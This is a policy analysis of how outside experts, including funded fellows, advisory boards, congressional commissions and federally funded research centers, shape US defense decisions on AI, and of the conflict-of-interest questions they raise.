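In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and congressional committees. Their salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also pointed to the funder's ties to leading AI companies, which included Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement "a conflict of interest" because it put people paid by AI interests in offices that might write laws on AI.

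Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, had fellows who disagreed about those risks, and didn't direct anyone to a particular congressional office. He said Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from it. Horizon also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on.

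This is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry about selection. A program can influence policy just by deciding which experts are capable and training them together, even if it never asks what they believe. But the host office also interviews the fellow, assigns the work, and can ignore the fellow's advice. Politico's reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any office adopted a policy it would otherwise have rejected.

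The law offers little protection against a donor's influence. Section 208 doesn't automatically cover a nonprofit's donors, and it doesn't apply to Congress, where each chamber has its own ethics rules.

Since then the sources of Horizon's money have become harder to see. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name better reflects its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show an $11.8 million grant in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. They show no Good Ventures grant in 2024, when about $10.9 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without their names appearing in the filings. Horizon may now have a wider range of donors, or the same donors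 may be giving by another route. Horizon could settle this by publishing the names of its major donors.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were also helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. AAAS has long placed scientists without regard to their politics, which is somewhat reassuring, but these donors had a more direct commercial interest in AI legislation than a foundation does.

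### Company ties in Tech Force

The government pays Tech Force salaries, so no donor funds the recruits. The program's partner companies have an interest in it because they lend it managers and may later hire its younger engineers. These partners include OpenAI, Palantir, Anduril and xAI, all of which do business with the Pentagon.

A manager on unpaid leave from one of these companies can keep receiving company shares. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded in March that these shares generally aren't illegal outside pay for government work if the company awarded them earlier for past work and treats people on other kinds of leave the same way. It advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before deciding whom to nominate. The opinion assumed a large, publicly traded employer with many customers and did not cover start-ups, so it gives less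 assurance to engineers from younger AI companies.

Under this opinion, an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares of an employer's stock could join the government for two years without losing them, but would have to stay out of any choice between that employer and a rival. The Justice Department didn't examine that problem in detail. OPM had asked it to assume that recruits would stay out of every matter affecting their employers, and had described the jobs as "discrete technology projects" outside policymaking. The War Force notice, however, promises "unparalleled exposure to policymaking" and lists strategic planning sessions among the possible duties. Recusal will be harder in those meetings than on a single coding project.

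Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that he would have refused to let people with AI stock advise the government on AI, and wouldn't have had an ethics lawyer "babysit" them. His rule would be simple to enforce but would exclude most of the experienced managers the program needs. The Justice Department suggested that a company with unusually close ties to an agency could decline to lend it staff, a milder precaution that the department didn't consider legally necessary. Under that approach, Palantir and Anduril would not lend staff to the Pentagon.

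Disclosure forms won't show where the younger recruits hope to work next. Partner companies have promised to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs (Fortune, 2025), and OPM doesn't necessarily expect recruits to stay in government. A general promise to consider alumni probably isn't the kind of job negotiation that triggers section 208, so a recruit who is comparing two companies' software and hopes to work for one of them next year may have no legal conflict of interest.

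This seems a more serious risk for the Pentagon than Horizon's funding. A donor who wants a particular AI policy has to persuade a fellow, who then has to persuade an office. A supplier benefits directly if a former or future employee prefers its product, and purchases attract less public argument than legislation. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping recruits off work that involves the partner companies they came from or hope to join, and by publishing how many recruits it has assigned to each company's products.

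### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has concentrated its technical recruits in the AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is part of the government's science and technology department and has hired technical staff on fixed-term contracts, with advertised pay of up to about £145,000. Senior recruits have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

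The institute hires for its own projects, so it avoids Tech Force's problem of matching candidates with distant agencies. New staff also join colleagues who test the same models, whereas a young engineer in an American military unit may have nobody nearby who can check their work.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. It is harder to tell whether the institute's tests changed any British decision about what to buy or restrict. The institute has also depended on companies' cooperation for much of its access.

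Tech Force's published project list includes deploying AI, building applications and modernizing data, but not testing frontier models. LawAI recommended adding such testing, partly because engineers can rarely do this kind of national security work outside government. The test range the White House ordered in June 2026 would be a sensible place to start, since a team there could serve several agencies and wouldn't need to choose a supplier.

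## When do advisory boards change a decision?

An advisory board has less power than a fellow who drafts policy inside an agency, because the official who receives its advice may ignore it. The boards that have most clearly changed American decisions about AI wrote text that people in power could adopt with little editing, at a time when those people already wanted to act. Later officials could drop the advice just as easily unless Congress had put it into law.

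### How a board's advice reaches an official

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, chapter 10 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* (2024), governs most panels of outsiders that advise federal agencies. To create one, an agency head consults the General Services Administration and publishes a notice that the board would serve the public interest. The agency must then file a charter, which sets out the board's duties, its cost and the official it reports to, before the board can meet. The board normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it. Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, though agencies differ in how they achieve that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

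The Pentagon's newest technical board, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, is a typical example. Its *Charter*, filed in February 2026, limits it to tasks assigned in writing by the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or the department's research chief. It can have up to 40 members, who serve for one to four years, but the department must renew each appointment annually. Outside members are unpaid special government employees, so section 208 applies to them unless they get a waiver. The Pentagon doesn't normally appoint industry representatives.

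Small subcommittees can do much of the research, but they cannot report directly to the department. The full board must debate and approve their findings before it sends its advice to the secretary or deputy through the research chief. The board is expected to meet four times a year and cost about $7.1 million annually. It is not allowed to advise on individual purchases.

A board that can't choose its own questions may see a serious problem that none of its assigned tasks covers. If members noticed that the Pentagon was testing AI models but not retesting them after updates, they would need an official to ask for a study, and an official who expected unwelcome advice could choose not to ask.

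The Pentagon does not have to follow its advisory boards' reports, or even respond to them. By contrast, when a panel that advises the president submits a public report, the president or a delegate has a year by law to tell Congress which proposals the government will act on, or why it won't act. Applying the same rule to Pentagon boards would take little work and make their influence much easier to trace.

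### Open and closed meetings

Advisory committees must meet in public unless the agency head gives written reasons for closing all or part of a meeting, such as the need to discuss classified information. A federal official approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can end a meeting at any time. A committee that meets in private must still publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

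The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to the CIA's advisory committees. Committees that advise the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are exempt only if the director decides that they can't comply for national security reasons. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3309, both agencies must tell the congressional intelligence committees about each new advisory committee, including its subject and members. The CIA could therefore have a panel of AI experts without the public knowing, though some members of Congress would know about it.

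### The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016 and first chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought technology and business leaders into the Pentagon as advisers. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon needed to reassure engineers whose help it wanted, and later that year it asked the board to propose ethical principles for military AI.

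The board spent 15 months consulting AI researchers, lawyers, officers and critics of military AI. It held public listening sessions at universities, accepted written comments, and tested its draft against realistic scenarios with people from the department. In October 2019 members voted in public to recommend five principles: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

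Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five of the Defense Innovation Board's AI ethics principles in February 2020 but changed some of the wording. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, while Esper's version promised to "minimize" unintended bias. The board also called for a human or automated way to shut down a system that behaved in unintended ways, especially if it risked escalating a conflict. The adopted principle kept the ability to shut down a system but didn't specify who or what would do it, and it dropped the mention of escalation.

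This is good evidence of influence. The department would probably have adopted some ethical principles anyway, since it had asked for them, but it might not have chosen these five. Anyone can compare the board's text with Esper's to see what the department accepted and what it softened.

The Defense Department then applied the principles in other policies. In May 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them under a new president. That November the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published guidelines and worksheets that turned them into questions for its contractors, such as who can change a model after deployment. In 2022 the department published a plan for putting the principles into practice. In January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09 to require that AI in autonomous weapons be consistent with them.

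It is much harder to find a weapon or program that the Pentagon changed or cancelled because of the principles. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that some of its AI policy was overdue, so at least some of what was needed to apply the principles was late. Some engineers probably tested their systems more thoroughly, but no public record shows which ones, or whether they would have done so without the principles.

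The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy didn't mention the principles, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. The strategy required officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. That language is a weaker limit than the principles, because an AI system can be unreliable or impossible to audit without breaking any law. Leaving the principles out of a strategy doesn't repeal them, but removing them from Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the department to update in June, would be more significant.

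A former senior defense official told Defense One that policy language was "window dressing" as long as testing standards stayed high, because the services wouldn't field bad software widely. That is a reasonable argument for giving test results more weight than principles, but the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees the services' testing roughly in half in May 2025. If testing weakens while the principles get less attention, neither can compensate for the decline of the other.

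The board's influence on stated policy lasted almost six years and survived one change of administration. It depended more on officials like Hicks, who repeated the principles and wrote them into rules, than on the board's own continued work. A secretary with other priorities could therefore end it by no longer mentioning the principles. By then the innovation board had no members to object, because the Pentagon had dismissed them all in April 2025.

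### What did the National Security Commission on AI get into law?

Of the outside panels on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) has the best claim to have influenced decisions. Congress created it in 2018 as a congressional commission, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines as a temporary, independent group that Congress sets up to advise or to commemorate something. It closed in October 2021.

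The commission said that over 19 of its recommendations had gone into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Executive Gov (2021) reported when the commission closed. Lawmakers were considering more for the following year's act and for other bills. The commission had an obvious interest in reporting a high number, and nobody independent appears to have checked the figure.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a much larger number that can't be right. It reports that "over 190 laws" included the commission's recommendations in 2021, but Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year.

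The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, is a well-documented case. In March 2020 NSCAI recommended that the center report to the defense secretary instead of the department's chief information officer. Congress had it report to the deputy secretary, nearly as high as the commission had asked, in an act that became law the following January. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had also urged the Pentagon in December 2019 to strengthen the center, so lawmakers might have done something similar without NSCAI. But the commission gave them a specific proposal when they were about to write the bill.

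Other recommendations became law in a weaker form. NSCAI wanted a committee of top defense and intelligence officials to oversee emerging technology, but the act said only that the defense secretary "may" establish one. A count of the recommendations that became law would not distinguish this permission from a binding order. Some of NSCAI's boldest ideas, including an academy for government technologists and a part-time digital reserve, had not become law when the commission closed.

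NSCAI's ties to Congress probably helped it most. No sitting members of Congress served on the commission, but the leaders of six congressional committees, from both parties, chose 12 of its 15 commissioners. The administration chose the other three. The committee leaders therefore had a reason to read the advice, and some of them sat on the committees that write the annual defense bill.

The commission also wrote its advice in a form Congress could use. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a table of proposed funding and draft legislative language. A congressional aide who agreed with an idea could copy the language into a bill instead of drafting it from general advice. By comparison, a Pentagon board's advice goes to the department, and someone still has to persuade Congress to pass any part that needs a new law.

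NSCAI was able to draft bills because it had its own staff. Its fifteen commissioners, busy executives and scientists, could hardly have done so by themselves. Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, had worked at the Pentagon and the White House, and NSCAI's *Staff List* also includes a general counsel. Agencies lent civilian and military personnel, and members of Congress and their aides worked closely with the commission, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*.

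The commission's temporary charter gave it a deadline. After submitting its 756-page final report in March 2021, it spent its last six months or so working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to carry out its proposals. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next defense act. Through that act, Congress in effect replaced some of the pressure that the commission could no longer apply. It required the Pentagon to report on what it was doing about NSCAI's recommendations and how much it was spending on each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

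NSCAI did some of its most successful work in private. It didn't hold open meetings at first, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission, which then opened its meetings. It had already sent Congress the March recommendations by then. Public meetings let critics see and challenge the commission's reasoning, but they don't explain its influence.

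### Eric Schmidt's two chairs

Schmidt chaired the innovation board from 2016 to 2020 and NSCAI throughout its existence. He sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019 and kept a large stake afterwards. He also invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up with Pentagon contracts, as WIRED reported in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021).

Eric Schmidt's companies stood to gain from some of the advice. The innovation board recommended that the Pentagon move to large-scale cloud computing, which Google sells. NSCAI recommended much more federal spending on AI, and when it approved its final report he said, "we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership." Other commissioners had similar interests. Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and Safra Catz ran Oracle, and both companies had competed for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

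In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and funds connected to him had kept investing in AI start-ups while he led the commission. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, said that someone steering the government's approach to AI shouldn't have been making such investments. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues more broadly that industry leaders are taking on a greater role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

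Schmidt's spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. The rules placed few limits on him. More spending on AI research would affect so many companies that it probably isn't a "particular matter" under section 208, so he could argue for it while owning AI companies. Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in 2018, so the board's advice on cloud computing didn't win it that contract.

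Another defense of Schmidt's involvement is that few people in 2018 understood both advanced AI and how to run a very large technology company. He was also wealthy enough that one more investment would make little difference to him. The advice appealed to lawmakers of both parties who had no stake in Google, which suggests it wasn't just a sales pitch.

But the commission recognized that members' interests could be a problem. Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, abstained from approving two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The chapters covered the Pentagon's digital foundations and speeding up AI innovation. Abstaining is a modest safeguard, though, because members can shape a chapter for two years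 before the final vote.

The Schmidt case shows a gap in the law more than misconduct by Schmidt. An adviser can push a whole market in a direction that suits his investments, and the public may never see a list of those investments. NSCAI could have reduced the problem by choosing a chair with no AI investments and keeping Schmidt as a member to retain his knowledge. At a minimum, it could have asked him to make no new AI investments until the commission closed.

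### JASON's report on AI

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on technical questions since about 1960. Most members have security clearances, and the group chooses its own new members. It works through a contract with a nonprofit research organization, so the Pentagon doesn't appoint its members the way it appoints members of its own boards.

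In January 2017 JASON published a study of AI research for the Pentagon. It found that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had made rapid progress but was weak on what the group called the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. These qualities matter more in military systems than in photo apps, because a commander needs to know when a targeting system will fail. JASON recommended that the Pentagon fund basic research on these weaknesses.

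The advice was sound, and the Pentagon's later principles called for reliable and traceable AI. But there is little evidence that JASON changed what the department did. In August 2016, five months before the study came out, DARPA had already announced a program to make AI systems explain their decisions. JASON's scientists, who came from outside the field, also misjudged how fast it would move. They treated artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities, as a small research field with little short-term relevance to defense, but general-purpose models became central to the Pentagon's plans within a decade.

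The Pentagon ended its JASON contract in 2019, saying it expected to need very few studies. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons took the contract over, and Congress then told the Pentagon to seek the group's help again. Another customer and supporters in Congress, rather than its right to choose its own members, protected JASON when the Pentagon stopped paying.

### When do agencies follow their committees?

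Tama (2012), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, proposed that commissions change policy more often if a crisis prompts them, the executive branch creates them, or their mandate is narrow. NSCAI met none of these conditions. No crisis had prompted it, Congress had created it, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018) described its mandate as broad. This one exception doesn't disprove Tama's general pattern. NSCAI may have succeeded because competition with China created some of the urgency that usually follows a crisis, and because it sent draft laws to the people who had asked for them.

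The innovation board's principles fit Tama's account better. The executive branch asked for them, the task was narrow, and the Google protest had embarrassed the department, though it was not a national crisis. But Tama studied temporary commissions, and the innovation board was a standing committee.

The best numbers come from medicine. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in a 2019 study that the Food and Drug Administration disagreed with its advisory committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. When the two agreed, the agency might have reached the same answer without the committee, because they often look at the same evidence. But these committees vote on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency soon has to make that decision. Pentagon boards usually give broad advice with no deadline for a reply. If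 a board had to vote on whether the evidence supports fielding a particular kind of AI system, it would be easier to check whether the Pentagon followed its advice, and the Pentagon would probably find the advice harder to ignore.

### The mass removals of 2021 and 2025

In late 2020 the first Trump administration removed several prominent members of the Defense Policy Board, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright, and appointed political allies to this and other boards. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, responded in early 2021 by ordering hundreds of the department's board members to leave while he reviewed more than 40 committees. His order removed the recent political appointees along with experts nobody had complained about.

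Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared the boards again in April 2025, after a 45-day review. In his memo, he called for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026). The department formally renewed the policy board that August but didn't name new members until June 2026, so the board had no members to give advice for 14 months, including during the 12-day war with Iran in 2025.

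Both secretaries removed every member, regardless of what each had recommended, so neither appears to have been punishing a board for a particular report. But an adviser who has seen this happen twice knows that keeping the post depends on staying acceptable to whoever is secretary, and the annual renewals make it easy to remove a single critic quietly. Some members will still speak plainly, since the work is unpaid and they have other careers, but others may soften their advice to keep their access.

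New secretaries have a fair reason to choose their own advisers, since they are more likely to act on advice from people they trust. But they could get most of that benefit by filling seats as terms end. Dismissing everyone at once abandons unfinished studies and loses the members' knowledge of how the department works.

NSCAI approved its final report in March 2021, while a review by Defense Secretary Austin had stopped the work of the department's own boards. Members of Congress had appointed most of NSCAI's commissioners. If Congress wants technical advice that a secretary can't stop, a commission is the safer choice, as long as lawmakers will act on the advice themselves.

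### The Science, Technology and Innovation Board

In January 2026 Hegseth merged the innovation board with the Defense Science Board, which had advised the Pentagon on technical problems for 70 years. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board would end an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups", according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). A single board may well save time, but it may also settle disagreements before the secretary hears about them. When two boards disagree about, say, how to test autonomous drones, a secretary can see that the experts aren't sure.

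By June 2026 the board had 33 members, according to a Department of War list. They include two former DARPA directors, Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker; a former acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller; and a venture capitalist, Shaun Maguire. The chair, Milan Nikolich, came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (Edwards 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*). Many of the others are retired officers or former officials. Its members therefore know the Pentagon well, but few have recently built frontier AI models.

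The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's first two studies, both ordered by Congress, aren't mainly about AI. One is about whether the Pentagon should change the status of a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The site's status affects how the department manages it. The other, according to the board's *Current Efforts*, is about which offices should build and deliver the department's software. That study could still affect AI, because whoever controls software delivery will help decide how quickly a new model reaches military users.

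The innovation board used to meet in public, while the science board met in private. When Defense One asked which practice the new board would follow, the Pentagon didn't reply. The board closed its three-day meeting in May 2026 because classified and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to separate, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). It scheduled another closed meeting for July. Secrecy would be harder to justify for a study of how the department organizes its software offices than for a missile range. The board doesn't appear to have published any findings yet, so outsiders can't judge its influence.

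### The Defense Policy Board and Marc Andreessen

The Defense Policy Board advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy, the size and makeup of the armed forces, and modernization. Pete Hegseth named 15 new members in June 2026, with former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair (Jamison, 2026, *Pete Hegseth Unveils New Defense Policy Board Members*). The best-known technologist among them is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

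Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text. The text says that at least eight of the 15 members have close ties to "the defense industry and foreign governments", which is a broader group than people who work for military industry. The article doesn't list the eight together, but these members fit its description.

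| Member | Tie described in the article | Does the member now work for the military industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | His firm invests in Pentagon contractors | Yes, as an investor |
| Christopher Williams | Runs a consulting firm with large defense contractors as clients | Yes, as a consultant |
| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at a consulting firm focused on defense and AI | Probably |
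| Tom Feddo | Founded a national security consulting firm | Unclear |
| Blake Masters | Invests in and advises technology start-ups | Unclear |
| Mike Garcia | Former Raytheon executive | The article gives only a past job |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for Saudi Arabia | No, he represents a foreign government |

On this evidence, three or four members work for the military industry, or perhaps six if the unclear cases count. That is between a fifth and two-fifths of the board, so the headline overstates the finding. The problem dates back to at least 2003, when the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to defense contractors.

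Andreessen's financial interests are unusually large. His firm has stakes in Anduril and the drone makers Skydio, Shield AI and Saronic, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*. The firm has also invested in OpenAI. Anduril received an Army agreement worth up to $20 billion in March 2026.

Supporters of such appointments argue that the Pentagon spent decades buying expensive equipment slowly from a few contractors while start-ups moved ahead in drones and AI. People who funded those start-ups can explain why a small company gives up on a military contract, or which technologies are ready to use. The Next Web pointed out that an investor in those companies would make the same argument, and Andreessen may sincerely believe it.

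Andreessen seems likely to have to recuse himself only rarely, although an article in The Next Web raised the concern that he might have to do so too often to have much left to advise on. The board mostly discusses broad strategy. A recommendation to buy far more autonomous drones from newer companies might name no company and count as too general for section 208, yet it could be worth more to his firm than any single contract. His financial disclosure form is confidential, so the public would have to piece together his holdings from news reports. The Pentagon could ask board members to agree to publish a list of the defense and AI companies they have a stake in, and attach it to any advice that would help those companies.

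## What can federally funded research centers do that the others cannot?

An engineer at a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can study rival companies' confidential data and spend months testing their products for the government, which advisory board members and executives on exchange generally can't do. Many of the centers' staff also stay for their whole careers. But the government sponsors decide what the centers study and seldom publish enough for outsiders to trace a decision about AI to a center's advice.

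### How the arrangement works

A federally funded research center is supposed to meet a long-term need that neither the government nor an ordinary contractor could meet as well. The United States had 41 of these centers in February 2026, and they did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). Contractors run the centers under procurement rules long found in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025), model text for an overhaul of the regulation, moves those rules to a new subpart, 35.4.

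The agency and the contractor sign a sponsoring agreement, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits to five years. After a review, the agency can renew it for up to five more years at a time. The regulation requires reviewers to consider other sources for the work and to judge whether the center is still objective, quick to respond and up to date in its field. In AI, five years is a long time between checks on whether a center is up to date. With renewals, agreements can last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

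The rules give a center more access to government and company data than other contractors get, and in return forbid it from using that access to compete with industry for federal research contracts. Suppose two companies offer the Pentagon image recognition software. Neither would show its failure records to a competitor, but both can show them to a center, because it isn't allowed to sell a rival product.

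The Defense Department sponsors ten centers, which fall into three types.

| Type | What it does | Defense centers | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and analysis | Advises on policy, strategy and choices between options | Center for Naval Analyses, one center at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), three at RAND | $492 million |
| Systems engineering and integration | Helps write technical requirements, choose designs and check that complex systems work | Aerospace, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center | $2.7 billion |
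| Research laboratory | Develops and tests prototypes | Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, another IDA center | $1.6 billion |

University-affiliated research centers have similar long-term ties to the Defense Department, but they belong to universities, must help educate students, and can compete more freely for other work. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia, are themselves federally funded research centers. The laboratories work on nuclear weapons, energy, and basic science.

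Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs, so the department can't set one up for AI. It can still add university centers. The newest one listed on the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page is Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, founded in 2023.

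### How many people does the ceiling buy?

Congress also limits what the Pentagon may spend on the centers' technical staff. The fiscal 2026 appropriations bill set the ceiling at $2.886 billion, including no more than $461.3 million for study centers. The appropriations became law in February 2026.

The ceiling used to be expressed in staff years of technical effort, each equal to 1,810 paid hours, or about 45 forty-hour weeks. The Defense Department's undated page gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff years, and GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) reports that the department committed about $2.6 billion to the centers in fiscal 2021. Dividing the two gives roughly $430,000 per staff year, including overhead. At that rate, the 2026 ceiling would pay for about 6,700 full-time people, or about 5,600 if costs have risen by 20% since 2021. Both estimates are rough, because the staff-year ceiling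 and the dollar figure may come from different years and some of the money paid for things other than staff.

Those people work on everything from satellites to shipbuilding, and the department doesn't appear to publish how many of them work on AI. A ceiling in dollars also makes AI hiring harder than a ceiling in staff years would. An AI researcher who costs three times the average uses as much of a dollar ceiling as three average colleagues, but would count as one person under a staff-year ceiling. Gallo still describes the limit as one on staff years, which the department divides among the centers, so both may apply in practice.

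The staffing ceiling excludes a lot of the centers' work, including anything they do for other agencies or with intelligence funding. GAO counted only six staff years in fiscal 2021 at the IDA center that works for the National Security Agency, although that center's contract was worth about $713 million over nearly ten years. Some of the centers' AI work for intelligence agencies may therefore be missing from the staffing figures.

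Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers far exceeded the ceiling, and that some work had to wait for later years. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would raise the ceiling by 5%, to $3.03 billion, for fiscal 2027. The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November.

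### What AI work have the centers done?

IDA supported the Pentagon's operational test office, which by law must approve a major weapon before full production. IDA's researchers studied how to test machines whose behavior is hard to predict, and in 2020 they published a roadmap for judging whether autonomous systems are trustworthy. In December 2024 the test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. IDA's research probably helped with the manual, but no public draft shows what difference it made.

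The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University studied a related problem for the Pentagon's research office: how to tell whether soldiers trust an autonomous weapon as much as its reliability justifies. A soldier with too much trust may not step in when the weapon picks the wrong target, and one with too little may ignore a correct warning. The institute published a guidebook for developers and testers in 2025, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have made it mandatory. If the update to Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June 2026 adopted the guidebook's methods, that would be good evidence of the institute's influence.

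In February 2025, MITRE researchers published OCCULT, a set of tests that measure how much language models could help with cyberattacks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of one set of multiple-choice questions about offensive hacking. Answering questions is easier than breaking into a network, so the researchers also tested models on simulated networks. Results like these could help an agency decide which models to restrict, but no agency has publicly linked such a decision to OCCULT.

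Lincoln Laboratory, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped the Air Force develop a way to navigate when an enemy jams GPS. An aircraft can find its position by comparing magnetic readings with a map of the Earth's magnetic field, but its own metal and electronics distort the readings. Researchers from the laboratory, MIT and the Air Force used neural networks to remove the distortion, and the Air Force tested the method in real time on a C-17 transport plane in May 2023. The flights gave the Air Force, as sponsor, stronger evidence than a report would have, though it doesn't appear to have made the system standard equipment.

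RAND's clearest case is an older one, the December 2019 report that urged the Pentagon to strengthen its AI center. Congress had ordered the assessment in 2018, and the AI center commissioned it from RAND. The report also found that methods for testing AI fell far short of ensuring safety. RAND shares any credit for Congress's later decision to move the center closer to the defense secretary in the chain of command with the National Security Commission on AI.

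None of these cases meets a strict test of influence on the government. The Energy Department's laboratories offer a stronger example, although it involves a company's decision rather than the government's. Anthropic worked with them and with the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. In August 2025 the company said the filter was 96% accurate in early tests and already in use on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic would have struggled to build the filter alone because much of what makes a question dangerous is classified, and a reserve officer serving 14 days a year would also have struggled to build it.

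### Dependence on the sponsor

A center's engineers may know a weapons program better than the officer in charge of it, who will probably move to another post in a few years. They also have clearances and don't need the program to buy anything from them, all of which helps them give frank advice. But the sponsor approves every project and usually controls whether a report becomes public. If a center finds that an AI system fails in fog, the sponsor can fix the system, order another study, or ignore the report, and outsiders often can't tell which it did.

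The sponsor can also stop paying. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* (2025) gives the office's earlier size as 118 civilians, while Defense One (2025) gives it as 94 staff. Soon after the cuts, the Pentagon terminated all of IDA's tasks for the office. IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, wrote to employees that "we cannot sustain our current staffing levels as an organization", though IDA hadn't dismissed anyone when CBS News reported his letter.

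Hegseth called much of the office's work "redundant" and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that so few people could do the job the law requires, with more than 230 weapons systems to evaluate. Nothing suggests that Hegseth was punishing IDA for a particular finding, and CBS News couldn't establish which projects had stopped. Still, the timing was bad for AI, because the Pentagon ended IDA's tasks about six months after the office issued its manual on testing AI, and a year later the White House ordered standard methods for that testing.

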